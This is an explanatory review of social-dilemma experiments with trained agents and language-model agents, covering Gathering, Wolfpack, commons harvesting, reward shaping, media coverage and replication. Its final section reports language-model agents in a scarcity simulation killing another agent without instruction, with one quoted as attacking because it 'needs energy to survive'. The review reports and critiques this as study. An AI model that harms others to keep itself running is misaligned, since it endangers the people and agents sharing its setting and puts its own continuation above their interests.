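2. Draw a cooperator and a defector for each of the two players, and let them play an episode in each pairing.
3. Enter the rewards in the matching cells of a two-by-two table, and repeat with new draws until the averages settle.
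4. Check whether the averages satisfy the social dilemma inequalities.

Leibo and colleagues repeated this for each combination of apple growth and removal time. For Wolfpack, the cooperators came from environments with a large radius and team bonus, and the defectors from environments where both were small.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two cooperators average 30 apples each, two defectors average 18 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator gets 40 while the cooperator gets 10. Then R = 30, P = 18, T = 40 and S = 10. Mutual cooperation beats both mutual defection and being exploited, and 2R = 60 exceeds T + S = 50. Both greed (T − R = 10) and fear (P − S = 8) are present, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

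In Gathering, most of the settings that met the inequalities were Prisoner's Dilemmas. The greed comes from the chance to remove the rival and take all the apples. The fear comes from the fact that, against a defector, a cooperator gets a lower payoff than another defector would. Two defectors tend to tag each other in turn, so each gets some time alone with the apples, but a cooperator never tags its rival and so never gets that time. Some settings were not social dilemmas, either because mutual cooperation did not beat mutual defection or because neither greed nor fear was present.

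Depending on its settings, Wolfpack produced any of the three standard games: Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt. Leibo and colleagues put most emphasis on its overlap with Gathering. Both could produce a Prisoner's Dilemma, so someone who modelled them only by their payoffs would treat them as the same problem and expect much the same behaviour from both.

### Patience, experience and network size

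In the third experiment, Leibo and colleagues varied the agents' discount factor and amount of stored experience, compared two network sizes, and measured defection in both games.

More patient agents defected more readily in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because the apples gained by tagging arrive late, as in the worked example. When apples were very abundant, even the patient agents did not learn to attack. The Wolfpack result is harder to understand, because one might expect a patient wolf to be better at waiting for its partner. Leibo and colleagues do not explain it.

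Each agent learned from random samples of its recent experience, held in a constantly updated store. The default store held 100,000 steps, or 100 episodes' worth, and the alternative held a million. Agents with the larger store defected less in both games. Leibo and colleagues reason that a larger store gives an agent more experience of the other agent's behaviour, which improves dodging more than aiming in Gathering and helps the wolves coordinate in Wolfpack.

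A store ten times larger holds more experience, but much of it is older and comes from a time when the other agent behaved differently. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), who used Gathering as one of the test games in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, warn that such outdated experience can confuse independent learners. So the drop in defection could be due to better dodging, as Leibo and colleagues suggest, or to slower adaptation to a rival that is also learning.

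Network size had opposite effects in the two games. Agents with more hidden units fired more often in Gathering but hunted alone less often in Wolfpack than agents with fewer.

Leibo and colleagues attribute the reversal to a difference in which behaviour is harder to learn. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring its rival, but to attack, it has to track a moving target, turn to face it and hit it twice. In Wolfpack, a lone wolf only has to catch the prey, but a cooperating wolf has to catch it while its partner is close by. In both games the larger network was better able to learn the more complicated behaviour, which was defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack.

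If this explanation is right, the larger networks had no general tendency towards aggression. A small network may gather peacefully only because it can't aim well enough to make attacking worthwhile. The cooperation among wolves with larger networks isn't evidence of a general tendency to cooperate, either.

The explanation is plausible, but Leibo and colleagues infer it from the nature of the two tasks and do not test it. One could test it by making aiming trivial, for example with a beam that always hits the rival, and checking whether the gap between small and large networks closes. If the gap stayed as wide as before, the difficulty of aiming would not explain it.

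### Weak points in the design

The rate of fire is an imperfect measure of defection. It includes shots that miss, and it doesn't distinguish attacks from retaliation. During training, an agent that takes one action in ten at random fires about once in 80 steps even if it has learned nothing about the beam. An agent with poor aim may also fire more often than an accurate one, because it needs more attempts to get two hits. This matters most for the network-size result, because the explanation for it depends on accuracy, which the rate of fire doesn't measure. The number of tags, or of apples the rival lost, would have been a closer measure of defection.

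The payoff matrix partly makes up for this. Where the greed condition held, the "defectors" earned more against cooperators than cooperators earned against each other, which they would not have done by merely firing into empty space. Their aggressive policies gained at the expense of peaceful ones.

The matrix has its own weakness, because the cooperators and defectors came from different environments. The formal definition sorts policies by thresholds on a measure of behaviour, and *Fairness over Equality* still requires separate sets of cooperating and defecting policies. But Leibo and colleagues used a policy's training environment to assign it to a set, and policies from different environments differ in more than aggression. For example, a cooperator that trained among plentiful apples has had little practice at finding scarce ones and little need to dodge beams.

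This could change the type of game found. In the invented figures above, suppose the cooperator had learned to dodge, raising its payoff against a defector from 10 to 20 and lowering the defector's from 40 to 36. S would then be higher than P, so fear would no longer be a reason to defect, and the same environment would count as Chicken instead of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Mixing agents from separate training runs adds another uncertainty, which Lanctot and colleagues, a team that included three of the five researchers behind Gathering, measured. They repeated the same training several times, changing only the random seed, and then paired agents from different runs. The agents had become skilled at playing with one particular partner and scored lower with others. In one game, a form of laser tag in which each tag earned a point, agents that had trained together averaged a combined 30.44 points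 on the smallest of three maps, while agents from different runs averaged 20.03, a loss of 34%. On the largest map, the loss was 72%.

When the same researchers removed the tagging and let the agents collect apples, the loss almost disappeared. Agents that had trained together collected 147.34 apples and agents from different runs collected 146.89, a difference of 0.3%. Neither figure applies directly to Gathering as Leibo and colleagues designed it, because their game combines apples with tagging. The estimate of R is probably sound because it comes from two peaceful players. The other three payoffs involve at least one agent aiming at the other, and they may depend partly on how unfamiliar the two agents are with each other.

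Wang and colleagues produced cooperators and defectors in the same game by changing the reward. Each agent received its own reward plus the other agent's reward multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1. An agent with a weight of 0 is purely selfish, and one with a weight of 1 aims for the highest combined reward. In the worked example, an agent with a weight of 1 would gain nothing from a tag, because the rival loses exactly as many apples as the attacker gains.

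Wang and colleagues then blended the two trained policies to obtain intermediate degrees of cooperation. These degrees only rank the policies, so one with a degree of 0.6 is more cooperative than one with 0.3, but not twice as cooperative. The researchers used the blends to build an agent that estimates how cooperative its opponent is and responds with slightly more cooperation. In their tests, this agent cooperated with cooperative opponents and avoided being exploited by uncooperative ones.

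A policy learned from a shared reward shows what cooperation can achieve, but self-interested agents might never learn it. The policies that Leibo and colleagues used did at least come from selfish learning, the process they wanted to study.

The network-size result comes from comparing only two sizes, so it cannot show whether defection rises steadily with size, jumps once a network is large enough to aim, or levels off. That makes it a very weak basis for predictions about modern models. The larger network may also simply have learned faster, in which case the smaller one might have caught up with longer training.

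Leibo and colleagues also note that their model covers only the part of cooperation that arises "by habit", as opposed to conscious deliberation, because Q-learning belongs to a class of methods that researchers regard as a leading theory of how animals form habits. Psychologists who study human cooperation also consider factors such as trust, emotion and concern for others, and the agents had no internal variables that directly corresponded to these. The agents also couldn't threaten, promise or hold a grudge. People facing a shortage can do all three, so the effect of scarcity on the agents is a poor guide to its effect on people.

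### "Highly aggressive" AI

The experiment became widely known through news reports about aggressive AI. The researchers had themselves called the policies learned under scarcity "highly aggressive", by which they meant that agents fired their beams often. Many of the reports treated this aggressiveness as a state of mind. ScienceAlert opened with Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films, and told readers that DeepMind's AI turns aggressive when it "feels like it's about to lose". HuffPost UK's *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants* presented the work as an insight into the "psychology" of selfish machines.

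In Gathering, each agent's reward depended only on how many apples it collected. An agent that collected 50 apples received the same reward whether its rival collected 10 or 90.

The researchers fixed how long apples took to grow in each training environment and compared agents from different environments. They found that agents that learn under scarcity become more aggressive than agents that learn amid plenty. They did not test whether a sudden shortage makes peaceful agents turn violent. Several reports also misdescribed the shortage, suggesting that a single pair of agents changed their behaviour as supplies ran out. According to ScienceAlert, the agents turned on each other "as soon as the apples began to dwindle", and Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation* likewise described a peaceful start and then a shrinking pile of fruit.

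Quartz's *Google’s AI got “highly aggressive” when competition got stressful* also overstated the amount of training. It reported 40 million rounds of the game, but the figure refers to single steps, and each episode had 1,000 steps.

Reporters were most alarmed by the claim that more intelligent agents were more aggressive. DeepMind had invited this reading in the blog post that accompanied the paper, where Leibo and colleagues wrote that agents capable of more complex strategies tagged their rivals more often, "no matter how we vary the scarcity of apples". In the *Fortune* article *Google is Studying How Robots Will Collaborate*, Morris (2017) turned this into a claim that smart robots have "no inherent hesitation to harm one another" and would presumably treat people in the same way. The experiment provides no evidence that robots would treat people this way, since no people took part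 and nothing in the game represented harm to a person. These agents did have no inherent hesitation to harm one another, but only because their reward gave no weight to harming a rival.

The blog post also reported the opposite result for Wolfpack, and some of the coverage included it. Morris mentioned it but doubted whether agents that only maximise gains can tell us much about human economies. Quartz and Engadget reported the reversal and explained that attacking was the more complex behaviour. The Bloomberg report that TechCentral reprinted did the same, despite its headline about robot overlords. ScienceAlert and HuffPost UK described Wolfpack as a game that rewards cooperation but left out the effect of network size there, so they reported only the link between larger networks and aggression. A later IFLScience article traced the talk of aggression back to the paper and presented the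 study as one about how cooperation develops.

The researchers also contributed to the human comparisons. Leibo told *Wired* that the environment and learning can give rise to some "human-like behaviour". He meant that the environment shapes behaviour, but a reader could easily think he meant that the agents had developed human motives.

### Does the choice of game decide the result?

Some critics thought there was little to report. Loukides found it unsurprising that agents fire a weapon when a game provides one. REINS's *Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma*, a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, objected more broadly. Its author was surprised that the researchers seemed surprised, because "of course it all depends on the game". The post argued that some games favour cooperation and others don't, and that more sophisticated strategies make the difference clearer.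 The author found it "fairly obvious" why the agents cooperated more in one game than in the other.

The post reverses the network-size results, saying that greater complexity led to more cooperation in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. This may be a slip, and the general objection doesn't depend on it. But it weakens the claim that the results were obvious, because the author found the opposite results obvious. Anyone who argues that everything depends on the game still has to say which feature of the game matters and in which direction it works.

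Gathering and Wolfpack can both have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, yet giving agents a larger neural network made defection more common in Gathering and less common in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of learning each behaviour matters separately from its payoff, and that no adjustment of the four payoffs in a matrix game can represent it. They accept that a more realistic model isn't automatically better, and that the simpler matrix games would have been preferable if the sequential games had led to the same conclusions.

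REINS could accept all this, since difficulty of learning is also a feature of the game. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the finding is informative. Much of the earlier work on social dilemmas predicted behaviour from payoffs alone, and the finding is informative for anyone who would have done the same. Someone who already expected behaviour to depend on every detail of a game still learns one detail that matters.

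The comparison also has a gap that REINS did not mention. Wolfpack produced Chicken and Stag Hunt matrices as well as Prisoner's Dilemmas, but Leibo and colleagues do not report the network-size effect separately for each type. The increase in cooperation among wolves with larger networks might have come mainly from Stag Hunt settings, where a player does best to cooperate with a partner that cooperates. In that case, the payoffs could explain some of the difference between the two games. A cleaner test would keep the payoffs the same and change only how hard the game is to play.

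Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) came close to this test in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*. They built a Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid with two agents, a stag and two plants. If the agents reached the stag together, they got 25 points each. An agent that reached it alone lost 1, and a plant gave 2. These rewards were the same in all eight versions of the game, which differed in whether the agents and the stag started in fixed or random places, and in whether the stag moved towards the nearest agent or at random.

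Independent learners trained five times in each version. In five of the eight versions, they often hunted together. In the other three, they almost always settled for plants, and their combined reward rarely rose above 4, although two successful hunters would have earned 50. Games with the same rewards for the same outcomes therefore led to very different behaviour. This supports the central argument of Leibo and colleagues, using a different game and learning algorithm.

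Yasir and colleagues attribute the failures to complexity, meaning the number of features that vary at random. Their results suggest that the kind of feature matters more than the number. In all three versions where cooperation failed, the stag moved at random, and in one of them nothing else was random. Agents still learned to hunt together when both they and the stag started in random places but the stag moved towards them. A stag that approaches the agents is easier to catch together, so the results also fit the idea that agents cooperate more when cooperating is easier.

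Anyone using one of these games to model a real conflict therefore needs to know how hard each behaviour is to learn, as well as what each side stands to gain. In a situation like Gathering, peaceful behaviour is the easy default and attacks take skill, so more capable learners may fight more. In a situation like Wolfpack, working alone is the default and cooperation takes skill, so more capable learners may cooperate more. Leibo and colleagues suggested extending the approach to the use of renewable resources, and later researchers did so in a commons game with twelve agents. There too, restraint may be harder or easier to learn than overuse, and the payoffs alone are not enough to tell which.

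## Later experiments with small trained agents

In Gathering, an apple always grew back after a fixed time, so the two players could fight over the supply but could not destroy it. A fishery, by contrast, stops producing fish if too few are left to breed. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) built a game around such a resource in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. As in Gathering, the agents were independent learners with small deep Q-networks, but there were twelve of them, and fighting had a very different effect.

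### An orchard that can run out

The players collect apples, worth 1 point each, on a grid. Whether an apple grows back depends on how many others remain within two squares of its place:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never grows back |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

If the agents strip a patch completely, nothing grows there until the episode ends after 1,000 steps and the map resets. Every player also has a beam that can remove another player from the game for 25 steps with one hit. As in Gathering, neither player gains or loses points directly from a hit.

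Taking the last apple in a patch earns an agent 1 point now, but leaving it lets the patch regrow. Suppose the patch would then yield three more apples later. An agent with the patch to itself does better to wait, and Perolat and colleagues found that a single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably and nearly optimally. If twelve agents share the patch equally, each can expect only a quarter of an apple from waiting, and another agent may take the last one anyway.

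Later researchers usually call this game Harvest or Commons Harvest, but some call it Gathering, the name of the earlier game. Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021), for example, test their algorithms in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* on a game they call "Gathering", in which apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby. A result for "Gathering" may therefore concern either game, and attacks can protect the apple supply only in the commons game.

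### Four measures of a group

One agent's score is a poor guide to how the whole group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues track four measures:

- Efficiency is the number of apples the group collects per step.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.
- Sustainability is the average step at which the agents collect their apples.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play, as opposed to serving a time-out.

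With N agents, of which agent i collects Rᵢ apples, the formula for equality is:

E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

If three agents collect 60, 30 and 30 apples, the double sum is 2 × (30 + 30 + 0) = 120, because it counts each pair twice. The divisor is 2 × 3 × 120 = 720, so equality is 1 − 120/720, or about 0.83. If one agent took all 120 apples, equality would fall to about 0.33.

The sustainability score is informative only alongside efficiency. A group that harvests at a steady rate throughout the episode scores about 500, and one that strips the map at a steady rate in the first 300 steps scores about 150. But a group that collects very little, at a steady rate throughout the episode, also scores about 500.

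### How fighting preserved the apples

Training went through three phases. In the first, which the researchers call naivety, the agents wandered at random and picked up apples they came across. They soon stopped firing, since it brought no benefit they could detect, and got better at finding dense patches of apples. Apples stayed plentiful until about episode 900.

Then the agents became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map of apples about halfway through each episode. At the low point of this phase, called tragedy, they collected less than half as many apples as at the very start of training, when they were acting at random.

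The recovery began at about episode 1,500 and resulted from fighting. When apples were very scarce, agents discovered that hitting a rival let them take apples the rival would otherwise have taken. They gradually began to fire when apples were more abundant too. Peace fell steadily, but efficiency and sustainability rose until they slightly exceeded their original levels. Perolat and colleagues call this phase "maturity".

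This happens because attacks reduce the number of harvesters. If 120 separate hits land in an episode and each removes an agent for 25 steps, the agents together spend 3,000 of their 12,000 steps off the map. Peace is then 9, meaning that an average of nine agents are harvesting instead of twelve, so the apples have more time to regrow.

When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the end of an episode, and sustainability was considerably lower. This is good evidence that fighting preserved the resource, but it doesn't separate the effect of having fewer agents from other effects of the beam, such as keeping rivals out of a patch. Training nine agents without beams would show how much of the recovery comes from having fewer agents.

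A safety test that only counted attacks would have rated the group that destroyed its apples safer than the group that kept them growing. The link between scarcity and aggression is also less simple in the commons game, where fighting began when apples were scarce, as Gathering would suggest, but later occurred even when they were plentiful.

Whether firing counts as defection here depends on how many others fire. Perolat and colleagues compared policies that use the beam with policies that don't, varying how many agents in the group used each. Late in training, agents that fired always earned more than agents that didn't, so in equilibrium all twelve fire. But the average harvest was highest when five agents fired and seven did not, so the group did worse both when nobody fired and when everyone did.

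### Territories, walls and human commons

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents had a beam. That agent drove the others out of one area, stayed there and harvested it sustainably. It covered less of the map than the others and collected more apples, while the eleven unarmed agents exhausted most of the rest of the map. The armed agent had turned part of the commons into private property, so it faced much the same incentives as the single agent on the small map.

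The researchers then gave all twelve agents beams again and varied the walls. Inequality was higher on maps with single-entrance regions, which are easy to defend. When these regions were equally productive, the agent that first learned to keep others out gained a large but temporary advantage. When one region had denser apples, which therefore grew back faster, the others never caught up with the early leader. With several entrances or no walls, learning first brought no such advantage.

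People also divide commons into territories. Most laboratory studies of shared resources have asked participants only how much to take, but in some newer ones each participant steers a figure around a screen in real time and earns money for what it collects. Perolat and colleagues cite one of the newer studies, by Marco Janssen and Elinor Ostrom (2008), in which participants often cooperated by dividing the resource into separate territories. Perolat and colleagues also cite territorial arrangements among fishers, such as Maine's lobster fishers.

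The outcomes look alike, but people can reach them in other ways. Perolat and colleagues note that people bargain, try to build consensus and appeal to local officials, and that the agents could do none of this. The lone armed agent was able to hold its territory by force because the experimenters had disarmed the other agents. Perolat and colleagues suggest that trial and error may sometimes be enough to sustain a commons. Their results support the claim that this can happen, but don't show that the people in the laboratory established territories in the same way.

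### Making rewards depend on other agents

These agents were rewarded only for their own apples. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, added two penalties for inequality, taken from a model of human behaviour in economics. In a group of N agents, where agent i has received rᵢ, its adjusted reward is:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − [α / (N − 1)] Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β / (N − 1)] Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

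The α term subtracts from an agent's reward when it has less than others, and the β term does so when it has more. Hughes and colleagues liken these penalties to envy and guilt. Because agents collect apples at different times, the comparison uses a running total in which recent apples count for more.

The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. If one of five agents has a recent total of 6 and the other four have 2 each, the leader's adjusted reward is 6 − (0.05/4) × 16 = 5.8, while each of the others gets 2 − (5/4) × 4 = −3. If one of the four could fine the leader 4 points, the adjusted rewards of all four would rise to 2, apart from any cost of imposing the fine. The envy term therefore gives agents a reason to punish whoever takes too much.

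Hughes and colleagues used five agents and replaced the time-out with a fine. In the commons game, the guilt term improved results slightly when all five agents had it, and the envy term improved them much more, even when only one agent had it. A fined agent stays on the map, so the improvement from envy can't have come from removing harvesters, as it did in 2017. They attribute it largely to timing, since overharvesting hurts the group only much later, but the envy term gives other agents a reason to punish it immediately.

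The results were different in Cleanup, a companion game in which apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted aquifer. The guilt term helped in this game if enough agents had it, but the envy term did not. People face a similar dilemma in Cleanup. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), participants who contributed more than their group's average collected fewer apples than the others in their group, but groups that contributed more collected more overall.

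The penalties require each agent to know what the others have received, and someone has to choose the weights. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested the same weights in a coin-collecting game while changing the size of the rewards during training. The agents with inequality penalties never did better than ordinary learners.

Altmann and colleagues propose DRIVE, a method in which neighbouring agents report their rewards and adjust them by the differences. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, this swaps the payoffs of exploiter and victim. With the payoffs used earlier, a lone defector would receive 0 instead of 4, and its victim 4 instead of 0. An agent then does better by cooperating, whether the other agent cooperates (3 instead of 0) or defects (4 instead of 1). This remains true if all the payoffs are rescaled. In a commons game with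 twelve agents and 25-step time-outs, DRIVE and an older method based on fixed tokens achieved the most sustainable harvests. However, DRIVE depends on honest reports, and a false report can impose an unjustified penalty.

Reputation is another way to penalize overharvesting. Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, trained ten agents in the commons game and had them form opinions of each other by fixed rules. An agent's reputation falls if others see it take one of the last two apples in view, and rises if it stands next to such an apple and leaves it. It also falls if the agent fires at another agent in good standing. The average opinion of an agent, between −1 and 1, is added to its reward at every step. Ordinary learners peaked at about 67 apples each and then declined to roughly 50, while agents with reputations ended above 110.

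Agents that did not share their opinions also ended above 110, so most of this gain did not depend on gossip. Sharing opinions with everyone increased the harvest further but made it less evenly distributed, possibly because the whole group targeted agents with bad reputations.

The agents had to discover for themselves how to move and when to fire, but the rules for judging conduct already specify which apples to leave. Wu and Silva's emphasis on the agents having to discover cooperative strategies for themselves is therefore only partly justified. The reputation reward is also large: over 1,000 steps, an average reputation of only 0.2 adds 200 points, more than an agent would earn from 110 apples. The experiment therefore mainly shows that agents learn restraint when it is well rewarded.

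### Agents that reciprocate

Reciprocity can change a selfish agent's behaviour without changing its reward function. The classic example is tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat is harder to apply in the commons game, where no single move counts as cooperating.

In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained one selfish agent alongside four imitators. An imitator earns points for apples but loses points when its "niceness" differs from the selfish agent's. The penalty is proportional to the squared difference, so doubling the difference quadruples the penalty.

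In one version of the commons game, an agent's niceness depends on how many other apples surround each one it takes, up to three, with recent choices weighted more heavily. If the selfish agent starts stripping sparse patches, the imitators soon do the same and everyone's harvest falls. The selfish agent can then learn that it harvests more by holding back.

In another version, the imitators have to learn which actions are nice. A second network estimates how much each action of the selfish agent raises or lowers an imitator's future reward. In a two-player game where taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose 2 points, the network's estimates averaged −0.35 for such actions and almost 0 for harmless ones.

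Eccles and colleagues measure sustainability as a fraction of the episode, so a perfectly even harvest scores 0.5. Groups of selfish agents scored 0.1. Groups with imitators also depleted the apples early in training, but then recovered and had larger, more sustainable harvests. The version with ready-made niceness recovered faster and did better, as one would expect, because its imitators had less to learn.

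In a separate test in Cleanup, agents that learned to copy the selfish agent's actions, without matching its niceness, did no better than selfish agents. To influence the selfish agent, the others have to respond to its behavior within the same episode.

### Taking the other agent's learning into account

The selfish agent in these groups learned from experience that others would respond to it. In opponent shaping, an agent's training instead accounts for how its actions will change what the others learn. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced an influential version in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018), usually shortened to LOLA.

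A simplified Prisoner's Dilemma shows the idea. The payoffs are again 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when only one player defects. B moves first and cooperates with probability q. A always answers defection with defection, and answers cooperation with cooperation with probability k. A's average payoff is then:

V = q(4 − k) + (1 − q) = 1 + q(3 − k)

At present q and k are both 0.5, and A can raise k to 0.6. An ordinary learner treats q as fixed. With q fixed, raising k lowers A's payoff from 2.25 to 2.20, so A learns to be less generous.

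But B is learning too. B earns 3k on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so a higher k makes cooperation more attractive to B. If B's next update raises q by 0.1 × (3k − 1), q becomes 0.55 when k is 0.5 and 0.58 when k is 0.6. A's payoff after B's update is 2.375 in the first case and 2.392 in the second, so A now does better by being more generous. LOLA builds this kind of calculation into each update. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat and cooperate, while independent learners did not.

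A still pursues its own payoff in this calculation, so if A could steer B's learning towards letting A exploit it, LOLA would favour doing so. Altmann and colleagues note that opponent shaping requires access to the other agents' parameters and a lot of computation for deep networks, so they compared their method with published LOLA results instead of rerunning LOLA. Later researchers developed versions that need less information, and one descendant, Advantage Alignment, has been applied to language models.

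### A learning rule with foresight

Changing how agents learn can also change the outcome when rewards stay purely selfish. Ríos, Quijano and Giraldo (2023), in *Understanding the World to Solve Social Dilemmas using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put two agents in a small commons with a single patch, slow regrowth and few apples per agent. Some pairs used DreamerV2, in which an agent learns a model of its environment and uses the model's predictions to improve its policy. Other pairs used PPO or R2D2, two standard methods that don't learn such a model.

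The pairs without a model kept exhausting the patch, whereas the DreamerV2 agents waited for more apples to grow back when only one was left. Their models also predicted attacks on the other agent, which Ríos and colleagues interpret as a sign that the agents had learned the benefit of having fewer harvesters. Better prediction therefore seems to have favoured both restraint in harvesting and attacks on the other agent.

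All the agents trained for 2,000 episodes, and those with a model may have learned more from the same amount of experience. The others might have caught up with longer training, so the comparison doesn't establish that selfish agents need a model to preserve a commons. It does show that agents with selfish rewards can avoid overharvesting.

### Unfamiliar partners

In most of these experiments, agents that learned to cooperate did so with the partners they trained alongside. Lanctot and colleagues had already found that agents can lose much of their skill when they meet partners from another training run. In a social dilemma, these new partners may also exploit them. Du and colleagues explain that an agent meeting a stranger needs to cooperate with a willing partner, resist an exploitative one and adjust to unfamiliar conventions. It is unlikely to learn all this unless its training partners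 behaved in varied enough ways.

Melting Pot, a suite of games that DeepMind released in 2021 and later expanded, tests whether agents trained together also do well among agents they have never met. The suite includes versions of the commons game and Cleanup, and in 2023 it was the basis for a public contest in cooperation with unfamiliar partners.

Eccles and colleagues took a selfish agent that had learned to cooperate among imitators in Cleanup, made several copies of it and let them continue learning together. The copies soon cleaned less and collected fewer apples. The original agent had learned that cooperation brought it more reward when others reciprocated, and without the imitators, cooperation no longer did so.

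Language models have also depleted shared resources, despite having wider general knowledge than small trained agents. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models an extended commons game, and every team eventually exhausted the apples.

### Have other researchers reproduced the 2017 results?

The best-supported finding from the commons game is that ordinary selfish learners overharvest. Eccles and colleagues, Ríos and colleagues, and Wu and Silva all observed this, using different maps, learning methods and numbers of agents. Some of these researchers worked at DeepMind, but Ríos and colleagues were at a university in Bogotá, and Wu and Silva were at one in Houston.

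The recovery through fighting has much less support. Hughes et al. and Eccles et al. used fines, so their agents could not remove each other from the map. Wu and Silva's agents could. The ordinary learners among them were less peaceful than the agents with reputations, but they declined from their early peak with no reported recovery. Fighting can therefore preserve a shared resource, but not reliably. The outcome could depend on how many agents there are, how long a hit removes them and how fast apples regrow.

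The two best-known findings from Gathering are that scarcity increases aggression and that agents with larger networks fire more. For now, both rest on the experiments of Leibo and colleagues. No independent replication has come to light, though one may exist. Wang and colleagues reused the game with apples that returned after 40 frames and removals that lasted 20, but testing the scarcity effect would require training agents at several rates of apple growth and comparing how often they fire.

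Perolat and colleagues report the closest follow-up on network size in an appendix. They mixed agents that had one hidden layer of five units with agents that had two layers of 32, and plotted what each kind earned as the mixture changed. They draw no conclusion from the plot in the text. The plot shows earnings, not how often each kind fired, so it could not confirm or refute the earlier result.

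## Language-model agents in simulated scarcity

A language model's training text already includes famines, lifeboats, fishing quotas and advice on sharing, so the model starts a game with far more information about scarcity than the small trained agents had. Researchers usually leave the model's weights unchanged, though some train them further in the game. At each step, a program gives the model a prompt containing the rules, a description of the situation and often the agent's notes from earlier steps. The model replies with text that includes an action, and the program carries it out.

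A prompted language model can attack on its first move, without ever having gained from an attack, so its attacks need a different explanation from the shots in Gathering. Its behaviour depends on its training text, later training meant to make it helpful and harmless, and the prompt. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, describe an agent's behaviour as a joint product of the model and its setting, and cite studies in which language models' strategic choices changed with context. An experiment on scarcity therefore has to separate the effect of the shortage from the effect of the words that describe it.

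### Two agents and no food

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language-model agents in a 30×30 grid world modelled on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple programs compete for resources. Each agent sees the 5×5 block of squares around it. At every step it loses 2 units of energy if it moves or 1 if it stays put. It gains 50 units by stepping onto an energy source and dies if it runs out of energy. Agents can also send messages, give energy to a neighbour, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt lists these options but sets no goal.

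For their harshest test, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents next to each other with 20 units each and removed all the food. An agent that stood still would last about 20 steps, and it could gain about 20 more by killing the other immediately. Without outside help, both would die whatever they did. The researchers ran this trial on eight models, then repeated it with one added sentence: "You are a player in a simulation game." In a separate test, they told agents to fetch a treasure beyond a poison zone and warned them that stepping into the poison would soon kill them.

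| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy (no game sentence) | Obeyed the order to cross poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
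| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |

Masumori and Ikegami do not give the number of trials, but they probably ran six per cell, because every percentage is a multiple of one sixth. The sharing figures are also consistent with six trials. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.333 shares with a standard deviation of 0.816, which is what one trial with two shares and five with none would give.

If so, 83.3% means five attacks in six trials. A model that attacks 30% of the time would have a 12% chance of no attacks in six trials (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12), so the zeros are weak evidence that GPT-4.1 or the Claude models would never attack. GPT-4o's drop from five attacks to one could also be due to chance. If the extra sentence had no effect and six of the twelve trials were going to end in an attack anyway, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time.

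The trials show that language-model agents can kill another agent without being instructed to, since GPT-4o and both Gemini models did so. They don't show that scarcity makes attacks more frequent, because the researchers ran no matching trials with food. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked at times in the longer simulations, which had food and up to 60 agents, but those runs differed in many other ways.

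### Is it a survival instinct?

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human text gives models something like a survival instinct. The agents' messages seem to support this, as when one wrote "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack" to its target.

The table supports the conclusion less well. A general drive to survive should appear in both tests, but Gemini 2.5 Pro killed the other agent in half the scarcity trials and walked into lethal poison every time it was ordered to. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, usually gave energy away when it was close to death, which shortened its life, but refused to cross the poison in two thirds of the trials.

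A simpler explanation is that the models supplied a goal that the prompt had left out. The prompt mentions energy, death and killing, and little else is at stake. When given another instruction, such as fetching the treasure, several models followed it instead. Loukides's objection to Gathering also applies here, since the designers made attacking an option and stated its benefit. The researchers replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or plain "attack" and saw similar behaviour. This makes it unlikely that the word "kill" caused the attacks, but every version still offered the option to attack.

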